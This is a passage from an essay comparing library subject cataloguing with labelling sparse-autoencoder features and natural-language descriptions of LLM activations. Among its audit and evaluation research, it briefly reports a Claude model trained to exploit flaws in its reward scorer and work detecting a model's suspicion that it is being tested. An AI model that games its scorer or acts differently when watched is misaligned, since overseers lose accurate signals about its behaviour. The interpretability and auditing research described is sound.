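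A newer method still compares activations with candidates but doesn't need a permanent list of them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a program that proposes phrases for what an activation represents, turns each phrase into a direction, and ranks the phrases by how well their directions match the activation. One way to check the ranking is to substitute a different activation while keeping the same candidates. If the ranking doesn't change, it can't depend on what the model was representing.

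### What Cranfield found about words and lists

The second Cranfield experiment also compared words from documents with terms from a list. The team searched the collection with 29 versions of the index. Eight used single words from the documents, most of them after some grouping. Six used the *Thesaurus of Engineering Terms*, a controlled vocabulary. The other fifteen used concepts, which the indexers usually expressed in two or three words. The table gives the normalised recall Cleverdon reported for some of the 29 versions.

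| Index terms | Rank among 29 | Normalised recall |
|---|---|---|
| Single words, with different forms of a word grouped | 1 | 65.82 |
| Single words, with synonyms grouped | 2 | 65.23 |
| Single words, ungrouped | 3 | 65.00 |
| Thesaurus terms | 10 (tied) | 61.76 |
| Thesaurus terms plus narrower, broader and related terms | 16 | 59.17 |
| Concept phrases in the documents' own language | 29 | 44.64 |

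Cleverdon recalls that nobody had thought plain words could do so well. In his earlier account, *The Cranfield Tests on Index Language Devices* (1967), he treats term specificity as the most important factor. The thesaurus lost distinctions that the documents' own words preserved, while the phrases were probably too specific to match many questions.

Cleverdon and colleagues reported that grouping synonyms and word forms was the only change that improved on single words, though by less than a point. The experiment therefore doesn't count against every part of vocabulary control.

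For features, this suggests keeping the free-text labels and adding synonyms to them, instead of replacing them with headings from a thesaurus. Synonyms may matter more here than they did at Cranfield. Documents there had 33 words each on average, so a searcher who missed one word could still match another, but the labels in McCann's set average three words. A searcher who types "nouns" will miss the label "plural NPs" unless the system links "NP" to "noun phrase". Indexing the words in the passages that activate a feature most strongly would also make sense, because they are the closest equivalent to the documents' own language.

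The Cranfield experiments tested only searching. A researcher who wants to count the features for a concept, or match them across dictionaries, still needs one heading per concept. Neuronpedia announced in November 2026 that it had 1.3 million explanations from its community, which is already too many for editors to assign headings by hand. A program could assign each explanation to the nearest heading and keep the original wording beside it, so that a bad assignment would be easy to spot and undo.

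### Describing activations without a dictionary

Free description can also replace the feature dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) criticize SAEs for limiting every interpretation to combinations of entries from a "fixed vocabulary". Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), rebuilds activations as an SAE does, but from a few short paragraphs of English.

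An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the average squared error:

$$\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. Before this stage, both copies learn from summaries that Claude wrote of ordinary text. In early trials without that preparation, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The finished NLAs for three Claude models accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

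This is like replacing subject headings with an abstract for each book. An abstract can mention things the library has no heading for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. The SAE had features for individual habits like this one but none for exploiting the scoring system, which the NLA's descriptions mentioned directly. AI auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data identified the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

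Free text may not be the only reason for this result. The researchers trained both tools on general text that didn't mention the biases, but the NLA began as a copy of the altered model, which had already been trained on text about them. The SAE had no such advantage. A fairer comparison would start the NLA from a copy of the model made before that training.

Free descriptions are harder to gather by subject than headings are. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian or Korean, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could follow the problem by searching the descriptions for names of languages, which are almost a controlled vocabulary already. But when they looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested, the relevant descriptions ranged from "this is a safety evaluation context" to the names of particular benchmarks. The researchers had to write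 instructions for another language model about what should count, in effect adding a scope note after the descriptions had been written. A description that named a benchmark counted, but one that only mentioned an Indian chemistry exam format did not.

An NLA also generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing a million-token passage would take about 500 million tokens. An SAE feature needs only one label, which applies wherever the feature fires.

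### Identifying without describing

An NLA's descriptions can also be false. For a text about Korean history, one description cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real historical source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more reliable. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and check important findings by other methods.

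Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training objective itself allows false descriptions. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs a text that distinguishes it from other activations, and a false text can do that as well as a true one. Similarly, the barcode on a library book identifies the book without describing it. By contrast, the label "plural nouns" may correctly describe 101 features, but it doesn't identify any one of them.

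*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) gives experimental evidence that this can happen. It used artificial data for which the true content of every activation was known. Verbalizers and reconstructors trained together regularly developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false statements. In a released NLA for the open model Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the descriptions seem to have worked by conveying the gist.

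Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code based on particular words or their order. It is weaker evidence against a code made of false statements. If the verbalizer used "the text mentions a king" to signal something else, the French translation would preserve the false statement, and the reconstructor could still use it.

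Deleting individual claims tests more directly whether truth helps. On average, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, which suggests that it does. But the results for single descriptions were noisy, and the researchers could check only claims about the input text. Nobody has a comparable list of true and false claims about what the model believes. Šekrst and Geld point out that even successful experiments don't settle what a state represents. A state that makes the model behave as if it were being tested might represent a belief about testing, or just the artificial style of the prompt.

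### New words for machine concepts

Free descriptions and fixed lists both rely on words people already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think this is a mistake, because models may use concepts people lack. They mention a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised expert players and that nobody has fully explained. In chess, researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, so people can learn at least some machine concepts.

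Familiar names can also mislead. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, as a reminder that what the unit tracks may differ from human sentiment in ways nobody has looked for.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that a short name is worth having even though a longer description may always be possible. Without the word "house", people would have to explain the idea every time and could not form words like "houseboat". Cutter made an exception for subjects without an accepted name, and books on those subjects were harder to find.

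A new word is more useful than a feature number if people can use it in sentences and a model responds to it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They added a new token to its vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that token. The training examples paired, for instance, a request for "a {new word} answer" with a one-sentence answer. Across seven concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, the new words moved the model's behaviour an average of 92% of the way from its usual level to that of the training examples.

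They then asked the model to explain each new word, and tested the explanation by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. Longer explanations achieved 83% of the change on average, but the results varied widely. One new word, which made the model use "like" very often, reproduced the whole effect, while its explanation achieved only 32%. A plausible explanation can therefore leave out most of what a word does.

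When asked for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also made responses much shorter in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model that had never seen the new word. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym. An authority record could list it as a term that works in prompts, but a cross-reference from "lack" to brevity would confuse human readers.

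These experiments mostly taught a model concepts that people could already name, so they provide little evidence about concepts that only machines have. A better test would start with a feature that reappears in many dictionaries but has no label that predicts its activity well. Researchers could train a new word for it, show people examples of its use, and see whether they learned to recognize new cases, as the grandmasters did with the chess concepts. If they did, the word should become a heading; otherwise, the feature should keep its number, with a note of what people had tried.

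## Assigning labels and checking agreement between labellers

Once a vocabulary exists, someone still has to decide which of its headings each book or feature should get. Two trained indexers given the same book and the same vocabulary often choose different headings, and librarians have been measuring how often this happens since at least the 1960s. Interpretability researchers usually get one label per feature from one language model, so they can't see such disagreements.

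### Deciding what a book is about

Under ISO 5963, the international standard for indexing, the indexer examines the document, decides which concepts in it matter, and then translates those concepts into terms from the vocabulary. Few indexers have time to read a whole book, so they rely mostly on the title, contents page, introduction and conclusion. Two indexers may look at different pages, pick out different concepts, or choose different terms for the same concept.

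The second step is the hardest to define. In 1980 the indexing researcher Charles Bernier distinguished a document's subject from the concepts it merely uses. A paper that uses chromatography to test olive oil, for example, is not about chromatography. Other cases are less clear. In *Two Kinds of Power* (1968), the American library theorist Patrick Wilson examined four ways of finding a document's subject. An indexer could work out what the author was trying to do, judge which element dominates, count which concepts and references come up most, or decide what the work needs to hold together as a whole.

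Wilson's four methods can give four different subjects for the same book, all of them reasonable. Suppose a historian sets out to explain a cholera outbreak, but most of the book describes the city's water company, the person it mentions most is a doctor, and the argument connecting the chapters is about the politics of public health. Wilson concluded that "the notion of the subject of a writing is indeterminate". He also noted that writers use words such as "hostility" loosely, so an indexer who gave the word a precise meaning would find no books that used it in exactly that way.

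Hjørland thought Wilson had given up too easily, and that the indexer should ask which readers a document would help, whatever words its author uses. This question is definite, but the answer depends on which readers the library serves. A medical library might put the historian's book under cholera, and a business library under water companies.

Labellers face a similar choice, although a feature has no author. One might go by the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, another by those on which it fires most often, and a third by its effect on the output. The feature described earlier that fires on business competition but makes the model write about war has at least two reasonable labels. Unlike the subject of the cholera book, however, a feature's label can be checked against a program's exact record of when the feature fires, and it is false if it predicts the wrong passages.

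### Measuring agreement between indexers

Two formulas are standard. If one indexer assigns $A$ terms, another assigns $B$, and $C$ of the terms are the same, the measures proposed by R. S. Hooper in 1965 and L. Rolling in 1981 are

$$\text{Hooper} = \frac{C}{A + B - C} \qquad \text{Rolling} = \frac{2C}{A + B}$$

Suppose two indexers describe an article on whether vitamin D prevents broken bones in older women. The first chooses "vitamin D", "fractures", "older people", "women" and "dietary supplements". The second chooses "vitamin D", "fractures", "older people" and "osteoporosis". They share three terms, so their consistency is 3/6, or 50%, by Hooper's formula and 6/9, or 67%, by Rolling's. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same formula.

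Both formulas treat a near miss as a complete disagreement. If one indexer chooses "osteoporosis" and the other "bone diseases", they get no credit. The formulas also penalize differences in exhaustivity. If one indexer assigns five terms and the other assigns the same five plus five more, Hooper's score is only 50%, even though the second indexer used every term the first chose.

Karen Markey's 1984 review of tests of consistency between indexers found scores from 4% to 82%. In one of the best studies, published in 1983, Mark Funk and Carolyn Reid found 760 articles that the medical database MEDLINE had indexed twice. By Hooper's formula, the two sets of main headings agreed 48.2% of the time. Agreement rose to 61.1% for headings that marked an article's central concepts, and fell to 33.8% for combinations of a heading and a subheading. Even trained indexers with detailed rules and a well-maintained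 vocabulary disagreed this often, so perfect agreement is not a realistic standard for feature labels.

High agreement doesn't prove that the indexing is correct, as William Cooper pointed out in 1969 in *Is Interindexer Consistency a Hobgoblin?* Two indexers who read only the title of *The Salmon of Doubt*, a collection of writings by the novelist Douglas Adams, might both assign "Salmon". Their consistency would be 100%, but the label would mislead readers looking for books about fish.

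### Writing and scoring automated labels

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score labels for the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. The routine for labelling SAE features described at the start is much the same. One language model writes a label based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly. A second model, the judge, then uses the label to predict the feature's behaviour on new passages.

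Bills and colleagues ran this test by simulation, which takes a lot of computation because the judge has to predict a value for every token. Gonçalo Paulo, Alex Mallen and colleagues developed methods that need less computation and presented them in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The table compares simulation with three of these methods.

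| Method | What the judge does with the label | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token | Correlation between predicted and real activity |
| Detection | Picks the passages that contain an activating token | How well it separates active passages from silent ones |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature | How well it separates correct markings from false ones |
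| Intervention | Reads text that the model wrote with the feature altered | How much more likely the label seems than after reading unaltered text |

The same label can score differently on detection and fuzzing. Suppose a feature fires on the word "bank" when it means the side of a river, and its label is "rivers". The label would do well on detection, because the active passages are all about rivers. It would do worse on fuzzing, where the judge might see "boat" marked in one passage and "bank" in another and couldn't tell from the label which marking is correct.

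### Where the labels go wrong

A label based only on a feature's strongest activations can be too narrow. Suppose a feature fires on suspension bridges in general, but its sixteen strongest passages all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, though only 40% of all its active passages do. A labelling model that sees only those sixteen will probably write "the Golden Gate Bridge". That label can score 100% on a test that uses only strong passages and an equal number where the feature is inactive. If the test instead draws its active passages at random, the judge finds only 40% of them, and the score falls to 70%.

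*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early SAE paper, found that scores on randomly chosen fragments of text were significantly lower than scores that also included the strongest activations, although SAE features still did better than the alternatives. Not all later tests have adopted random sampling. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, draws its active test passages in proportion to how strongly the feature fires.

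Most tests also use equal numbers of active and silent passages, which hides how many false alarms a label would produce for a feature that rarely fires. Suppose a judge using a certain label recognizes 95% of active passages and rejects 95% of silent ones, so its accuracy on the test is 95%. If the feature fires on one passage in a thousand, a million passages contain 1,000 active ones and 999,000 silent ones. The judge finds 950 of the active passages but also wrongly picks 49,950 silent ones, so fewer than 2% of the passages it picks are active.

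The labelling model can also miss an obvious pattern. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows sample features with their labels and fuzzing scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All five examples for one feature mention the company Procter & Gamble, but its label describes short fragments of words, "often function words, articles, or prefixes and suffixes". The label scored 0.713. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that the feature was hard to interpret, when the problem is mostly the label.

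The opposite error, a high score for an inaccurate label, is more worrying. Another feature's label describes words starting with "Re", often indicating repetition, return or renewal. Its five examples are all names containing "Kre", such as Kreep and Kregen, and have nothing to do with renewal, yet the label scored 0.961. The judge probably needed only the letters "re" to recognize the correct markings, and the test didn't check the rest of the description.

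*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) points out that the usual procedure makes it difficult to separate the quality of a label from the interpretability of the feature. A score also depends on the labelling model, the judge and the choice of passages.

Testing labels on only a few examples adds chance errors. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) wrote labels from ten strongly activating examples and checked each label on five active and five silent examples. They kept labels with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.9. To pass, a label must lead the judge to find all five active examples and wrongly pick at most one silent example. A label that leads the judge to the right answer on 80% of examples would pass about 24% of such tests by luck, while a label with a 90% rate would fail about 46% of them.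 Some labels that passed are rather vague, such as "Human-related Processes".

Lamsiyah and colleagues rank the evidence for a feature's label. A label based only on selected activating examples has weak support, and one that also predicts activity on unseen passages has moderate support. Stronger support requires testing the label on difficult negative examples and showing that it distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

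### Good scores from random networks

If a high score shows that a label captures something the model learned, labels for a model that has learned nothing should score poorly. Heap and colleagues tested this with SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each token's usual representation.

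They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The difference between trained and random versions was clearer in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

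A random network's activations still differ from one word to another, and one commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argues that this explains most of the result. SAEs trained on random networks find features that fire on a single token, and these are the easiest features to label and predict. One such feature in Heap and colleagues' untrained model fires on "trainers", whether the word refers to tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes.

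Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this explanation. They calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained model. It was generally lower in the random versions, where features did not become more complex with depth. Only the trained model had features that were both widely spread and well described. One of these, in layer 20, fires on the beginnings of surnames such as Dunham and Jolie and scored 0.900. Heap and colleagues argue that an average score can't show whether SAEs have learned anything from a trained model, but they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing.

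Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE instead. One baseline froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder weights. A third, called soft-frozen, let each decoder direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. They labelled 200 features from each SAE with GPT-4o-mini and tested each label on 50 active and 50 silent passages.

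The soft-frozen version of one SAE scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version, but it may still have learned a good deal. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, so a direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn, and it determines when a feature fires, which is what the label has to predict.

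The frozen encoder is a better test of labels, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. That is still surprisingly many for random weights, but the weights were applied to the activations of a trained model, which have plenty of structure for a random direction to pick up. The fully trained SAEs also did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 reconstruction comparisons, and in 20 or 21 of 30 on two other tests. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

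The scores are still useful for detecting large differences. *Sparse Transformer* applies much the same test to 100 neurons from a model built to have few active at once, and reports an average accuracy of 0.866. Three ordinary dense models scored between 0.565 and 0.667. A difference that large is almost certainly real, but a difference of 0.02 may not be. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated a labelling test five times on one Gemma dictionary and got an average of 0.839. He calculated that two single-run averages have to differ by at least 0.016 before the difference is reliable. The score could not clearly separate four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, which uses nested dictionaries.

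Chanin measured how stable the average is, not how stable the labels are. Every feature could get a new label in every run without changing the average, as long as the new labels predicted activity about as well as the old ones.

### Features with more than one meaning

Indexers often assign several headings to a book on several subjects, but researchers usually prompt a language model for one description per feature. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that produces five. The method collects 1,000 passages per feature from the top 1% of activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model label each group. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which earlier researchers had marked as possibly having a single meaning, received separate labels for quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

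To test a label, the researchers had a language model write passages that fit it. They measured how often such a passage activated the feature more strongly than a control passage did, where chance is 0.5. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels averaged 0.85, while the single label from Bills and colleagues' method averaged 0.64.

That comparison favours PRISM, because the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt even if the method is no better. When the researchers checked this by giving each neuron labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of the five still scored 0.65. The fairer comparison is therefore between PRISM's 0.85 and this 0.65, which is still a substantial improvement. The average PRISM label also scored 0.65, about the same as the single label. One would expect this if some of the five groups reflected real meanings and others did not.

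SAE features showed no improvement. The best of PRISM's labels tied with the combined input-and-output descriptions of Gur-Arieh and colleagues on GPT-2 Small, at 0.57, and did slightly worse on Gemma, at 0.54 against 0.58. SAEs are supposed to separate meanings, so most of their features may need only one label. But the scores are so close to chance that the test may have worked badly on SAE features.

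One of the researchers also labelled the five groups for each of six features without seeing the machine's labels. The researcher and the machine largely agreed on a feature about units of time. For a more varied feature, the researcher wrote "separation" and "encryption", while the machine wrote "recollection" and "personal experiences". Six features and one person are far too few to estimate a rate of agreement, but the results suggest that labellers may disagree most about features with several meanings.

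### Comparing two ways of labelling

Meng, Guo and colleagues (August 2026) make a larger comparison in *SAEVerbalizer*. They add a feature's decoder direction to a language model's activations and train the model's later layers to produce a label from it, using up to 48,000 existing Neuronpedia labels as examples. The model is given no passages. They then compare its labels for new features with the Neuronpedia labels, which another model wrote from strongly activating passages.

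The best version's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's on 52.3% of 1,000 features whose existing labels had passed a quality check, and on 56.1% of another 1,000 that had passed a stricter check. Agreement was 80.5% on 200 features that had passed the stricter check and also had low numbers in the dictionary. These dictionaries are nested, so even the smallest one includes the low-numbered features. Before training, the same language model's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's on fewer than 3% of features.

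These percentages look similar to the ones for MEDLINE, but they are based on a much looser definition of agreement. The judge counted two labels as agreeing if they were synonyms, one included the other, or they had a strong direct association. By that rule "parrots" agrees with "birds", and perhaps with "cages", but neither pair would count as a match under Hooper's formula. The two labellers were also not independent, because one had learned from the other's work and could have learned its mistakes.

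The quality check matters too, because the features that passed it were unusual. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from one Gemma dictionary by hand. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the feature most strongly had no clear pattern in common. The other 45 had a clear pattern, but the existing label was accurate for only 23 of them, or 11.5% of the sample. Other dictionaries may do better, but users can't tell which labels are unreliable from a search page that shows them all in the same way.

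Comparing labels that disagree can show which is better. One feature had the Neuronpedia label "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new labelling model wrote "forever". In all the passages where the feature activated most strongly, it did so on the word "forever", so the narrower label fits them better. Testing the feature on "eternal" and "permanent" would show whether the broader label is also accurate.

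### A proposed agreement test

Interpretability researchers could borrow the indexers' test and report consistency beside accuracy. One proposal is as follows:

1. For each feature, draw two separate samples of passages that include weak, medium and strong activations.
2. Have three labelling models from different developers label each sample independently, which gives six labels per feature.
3. Prepare a common set of new test passages, including some that activate similar features but not this one.
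4. Have the same judge use each label to pick the passages on which the feature should fire.
5. Calculate Hooper's consistency for each pair of picks, and compare every pick with the feature's real activity.

If labels are compared by the passages they are used to pick, instead of by their wording, there is no need for a lenient rule about synonyms. Two differently worded labels count as consistent if they lead to the same predictions. But the test passages have to be difficult enough to reveal differences between labels. "Forever" and "lasting, enduring, eternal states" would lead to the same predictions on a test in which every passage that activated the feature contained the word "forever" and every other passage was about something unrelated.

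Six labels make fifteen pairs. Three pairs share a labelling model but not a sample, six share a sample but not a model, and six share neither. If labels from different samples agree much less than labels from different models, researchers should focus on choosing better passages instead of buying a better labelling model.

Accurate labels can't disagree much. If two labels each lead to the wrong answer on 5% of the passages, their predictions can differ on at most 10%. But labels that agree perfectly may all be wrong, so measuring agreement can't replace measuring accuracy. Measuring agreement is most useful when accuracy is middling, because it can help explain why accuracy isn't higher.

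Suppose a feature with two meanings is tested on 40 passages. It fires on ten passages about electrical transformers and ten about toy robots, and stays silent on the other twenty. One label is "electrical transformers" and another is "toy robots". With either label, the judge gets 30 of the 40 passages right, an accuracy of 75%, but the passages picked using one label don't overlap with those picked using the other, so the labels' consistency is zero. Both labels look mediocre on accuracy alone, but accuracy and consistency together suggest that each label describes half of the feature and that the judge would get all 40 passages right with a combined label.

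If accuracy is low but consistency is high, the labelling models probably share a mistake, such as describing the topic of the passages when the feature fires on a particular word. If both are low, the feature may have no pattern that these models can describe, and it would be better left unlabelled. Consistency could also be high because the labels are so vague that the judge picks almost everything. Swapping labels between features at random, as PRISM did, would show how much agreement arises that way.

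Language models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes, so people should label some of the features too. The full test requires six labels per feature instead of one, but a random sample of a few hundred features would be enough to estimate how consistently a whole dictionary would be labelled.

Chanin's repeated runs and Meng and colleagues' comparison of two labelling methods each cover part of this test, but neither varies the labelling model and the sample of passages separately. The six labels would also be worth keeping after the test. If five are "the Golden Gate Bridge" and the sixth, written from weaker activations, is "suspension bridges", the sixth may be the best description of the feature.

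## Bias in library classification and where it recurs in feature labels

Suppose three labelling models all describe a feature as "criminal slang", but it fires on ordinary sentences in African American English that have nothing to do with crime. A consistency test would count the label as a success because the models agree. An accuracy test might also miss the problem, because a judge with the same bias would use the label to correctly pick the passages that activate the feature.

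Librarians have argued since the late 1960s about prejudices that a whole profession can share without noticing. The cases they documented arise in several ways, and each may have a counterpart in a feature dictionary.

### Unequal space

Dewey's 1876 scheme has ten divisions for religion. Seven, from 220 to 280, cover the Bible and Christianity, and one, 290, covers all other religions. The standard arrangement still broadly follows this allocation, with the Bible at 220 and the Qur'an at 297.122. Literary warrant explains part of the imbalance, since American libraries of the time held mostly Christian books.

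SAEs probably have a similar imbalance. A concept's frequency in the training text largely determines whether it gets a feature, so a dictionary trained mainly on English should have more specific features for the concerns of English speakers. This is an inference from the frequency results for Claude, not a measurement of how well dictionaries cover different languages. *LLMs for Explainable AI*, a 2025 survey, warns that a model may respond better in English than in less common languages. If that applies to labelling models, the concerns of people who speak those languages would have both fewer features and poorer labels.

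There is some evidence that labels cover social groups unequally. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) looked for features that responded differently to stereotyped answers and their alternatives. One question describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book a cab by phone and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't include the answer, and the stereotyped one is "grandfather". For each of six social categories, the researchers kept the three features with the largest differences at each location they examined in the model.

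This produced 1,741 features from Llama-Scope, a set of dictionaries trained on English text, but Neuronpedia had labels for only 139 of them. Of the labelled features, 38 came from the gender identity category and 8 from socioeconomic status, although the same selection rule was used for both. The gap may have a mundane cause, such as which parts of the model had been labelled so far. Even so, a user who searched the labels would find much more about gender than about class.

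### An unmarked default

In 1951 David Haykin, who ran subject cataloguing at the Library of Congress, wrote that a heading should be the one a reader will look for. Critics asked which reader he meant. In *Three Decades Since Prejudices and Antipathies*, Knowlton (2005) quotes Joan Marshall, who answered in 1977 that the imagined reader was American or Western European, Christian, white, heterosexual and male. He also quotes Hope Olson, who wrote in 2000 of the "exclusionary cultural supremacy" of this mainstream group.

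In 1971 the Library's list had headings for Jewish criminals and "Negro criminals", but not for criminals of other American ethnic groups. By July 2003 it had added Irish American, Italian American and several other groups, but Knowlton found no heading for white criminals. The list thus presented some people's ethnicity as relevant to crime and left out other people's.

An SAE can produce the same asymmetry without any prejudice in its design. Its decoder adds a constant to every reconstruction, and the sparsity penalty does not apply to that constant. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 for passages set in America and 0 for passages set elsewhere, and 90% of the training passages are set there.

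1. A feature for American settings, with a constant of 0, fires at 1 on 90% of passages. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the average penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
2. If the constant is 1 instead, American passages need no feature at all. A feature with direction −1 fires at 1 on the other 10%, and the average penalty falls to 0.01.

Both versions reconstruct every passage exactly, but training favours the second, which has an entry for foreign settings but none for American ones. If the two kinds of passage were equally common, both versions would receive the same penalty.

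Real activations are less tidy, and the evidence that this happens in practice is weak. Of the features Tumurchuluun and colleagues labelled, ten concern LGBTQ+ identity terms, while only two belong to a group that covers both heterosexuality, as a contrast, and pride. That fits the pattern, but writers also name heterosexuality less often, and the researchers had selected features for their response to stereotypes. The gender features cover both men and women.

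### Offensive and outdated terms

Sanford Berman's *Prejudices and Antipathies* (1971) went through the Library's headings about people and proposed remedies for many that he found objectionable. His targets included "Yellow peril", "Jewish question" and "Idiot asylums". Knowlton checked 225 of the headings against the list as it stood in July 2003:

| Outcome | Headings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed almost exactly as Berman suggested | 88 | 39% |
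| Changed in a way that partly met his objection | 54 | 24% |
| Not changed as he suggested | 80 | 36% |

The counts add up to 222, three short of the total. For some of the unchanged headings, the Library disagreed with Berman or solved the problem differently, so not all of them are surviving prejudices. Knowlton thought the main remaining faults were religious headings that assumed a Christian meaning and headings for American history and geography that didn't name the country.

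The heading "Illegal aliens" took longer to change. Students at Dartmouth College came across it in 2014 and campaigned against it. Two years later, according to Roll Call's *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term 'Illegal Aliens'* (2016), the Library announced that it would switch to "noncitizens" and "unauthorized immigration", which meant revising about 6,900 catalogue records. C&RL News' *Washington Hotline* reports that a House subcommittee instructed the Library to keep headings that matched the wording of federal law, where practicable. The full Appropriations Committee narrowly voted the same way, according to PBS's *GOP reinstates usage of 'illegal alien' in Library of Congress' records*.

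The Library finally dropped the heading in November 2021. The American Library Association's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive 'Illegal aliens' Subject Headings* (2021) called the old terms "outdated and dehumanizing". Cataloguers now use two headings together, "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration", according to GPO's *Discontinuing Use of the Subject Headings "Aliens" and "Illegal Aliens"*. The pair is less precise than a single heading, because a book with one chapter on foreign students and another on smuggling could get both without discussing anyone who had immigrated illegally.

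Labelling models are trained on text from many decades, so their labels could contain outdated terms or stereotypes. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) gave three models 15 pairs of sentences with matching meanings, one in Standard American English and one in African American English. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 were less likely to answer "yes" when asked whether to trust the African American English speakers. Claude Haiku gave those speakers names such as Deshawn and Jamal, which it did not give to the Standard American English speakers. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, and the experiment did not involve feature labels. But a labelling model has to describe what passages have in common, and if the passages are in African American English, it could easily describe an imagined speaker instead of the dialect.

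### Scattered and left over

Correcting one bias can create another. In 1971 the Library filed poetry by Black writers under headings that began with "Negro poetry", which kept it together but apart from other poetry. By 2003 the headings were "American poetry – African American authors", "Brazilian poetry – Black authors" and so on. These headings placed the poets within their national literatures, but an alphabetical list no longer kept their work together. Cross-references can restore such a group, but only if someone adds them. Knowlton found, for example, that the new heading for Irish American criminals had no cross-reference to Irish Americans.

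Features can scatter in the same way. The labelled disability features in Llama-Scope fall into separate families for autism, psychosis, depression and anxiety, and chronic illness. A search for only "disability" could miss most of them, although links to a broader concept would help. Features for one group might also scatter across languages. When Tumurchuluun and colleagues switched off individual features in four sets of dictionaries, the effect on stereotyped output was similar across languages for only 6% to 18% of features. This is indirect evidence at best, because a feature can fire on the same concept in three languages and still affect the output differently in each.

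Some things fit only in a scheme's class for whatever is left. In Dewey, 299 is for religions "not provided for elsewhere", including many African and Native American religions. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999) draws attention to such residual classes and also examines racial classification under apartheid. South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 defined a "coloured person" as someone who was neither white nor a "native". Such a definition gives no information about what the people it covers have in common.

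The closest thing to a residual class in a feature dictionary is its unlabelled entries, which made up 1,602 of the 1,741 stereotype-linked features. A broad feature might also become a residual class. If a language is too rare in the training text to get its own features, the only feature that responds to it may be one for "non-English text". This risk is again an inference from frequency. Running passages in many languages through a model and counting how many distinct features respond to each would help test it.

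### What ImageNet inherited from WordNet

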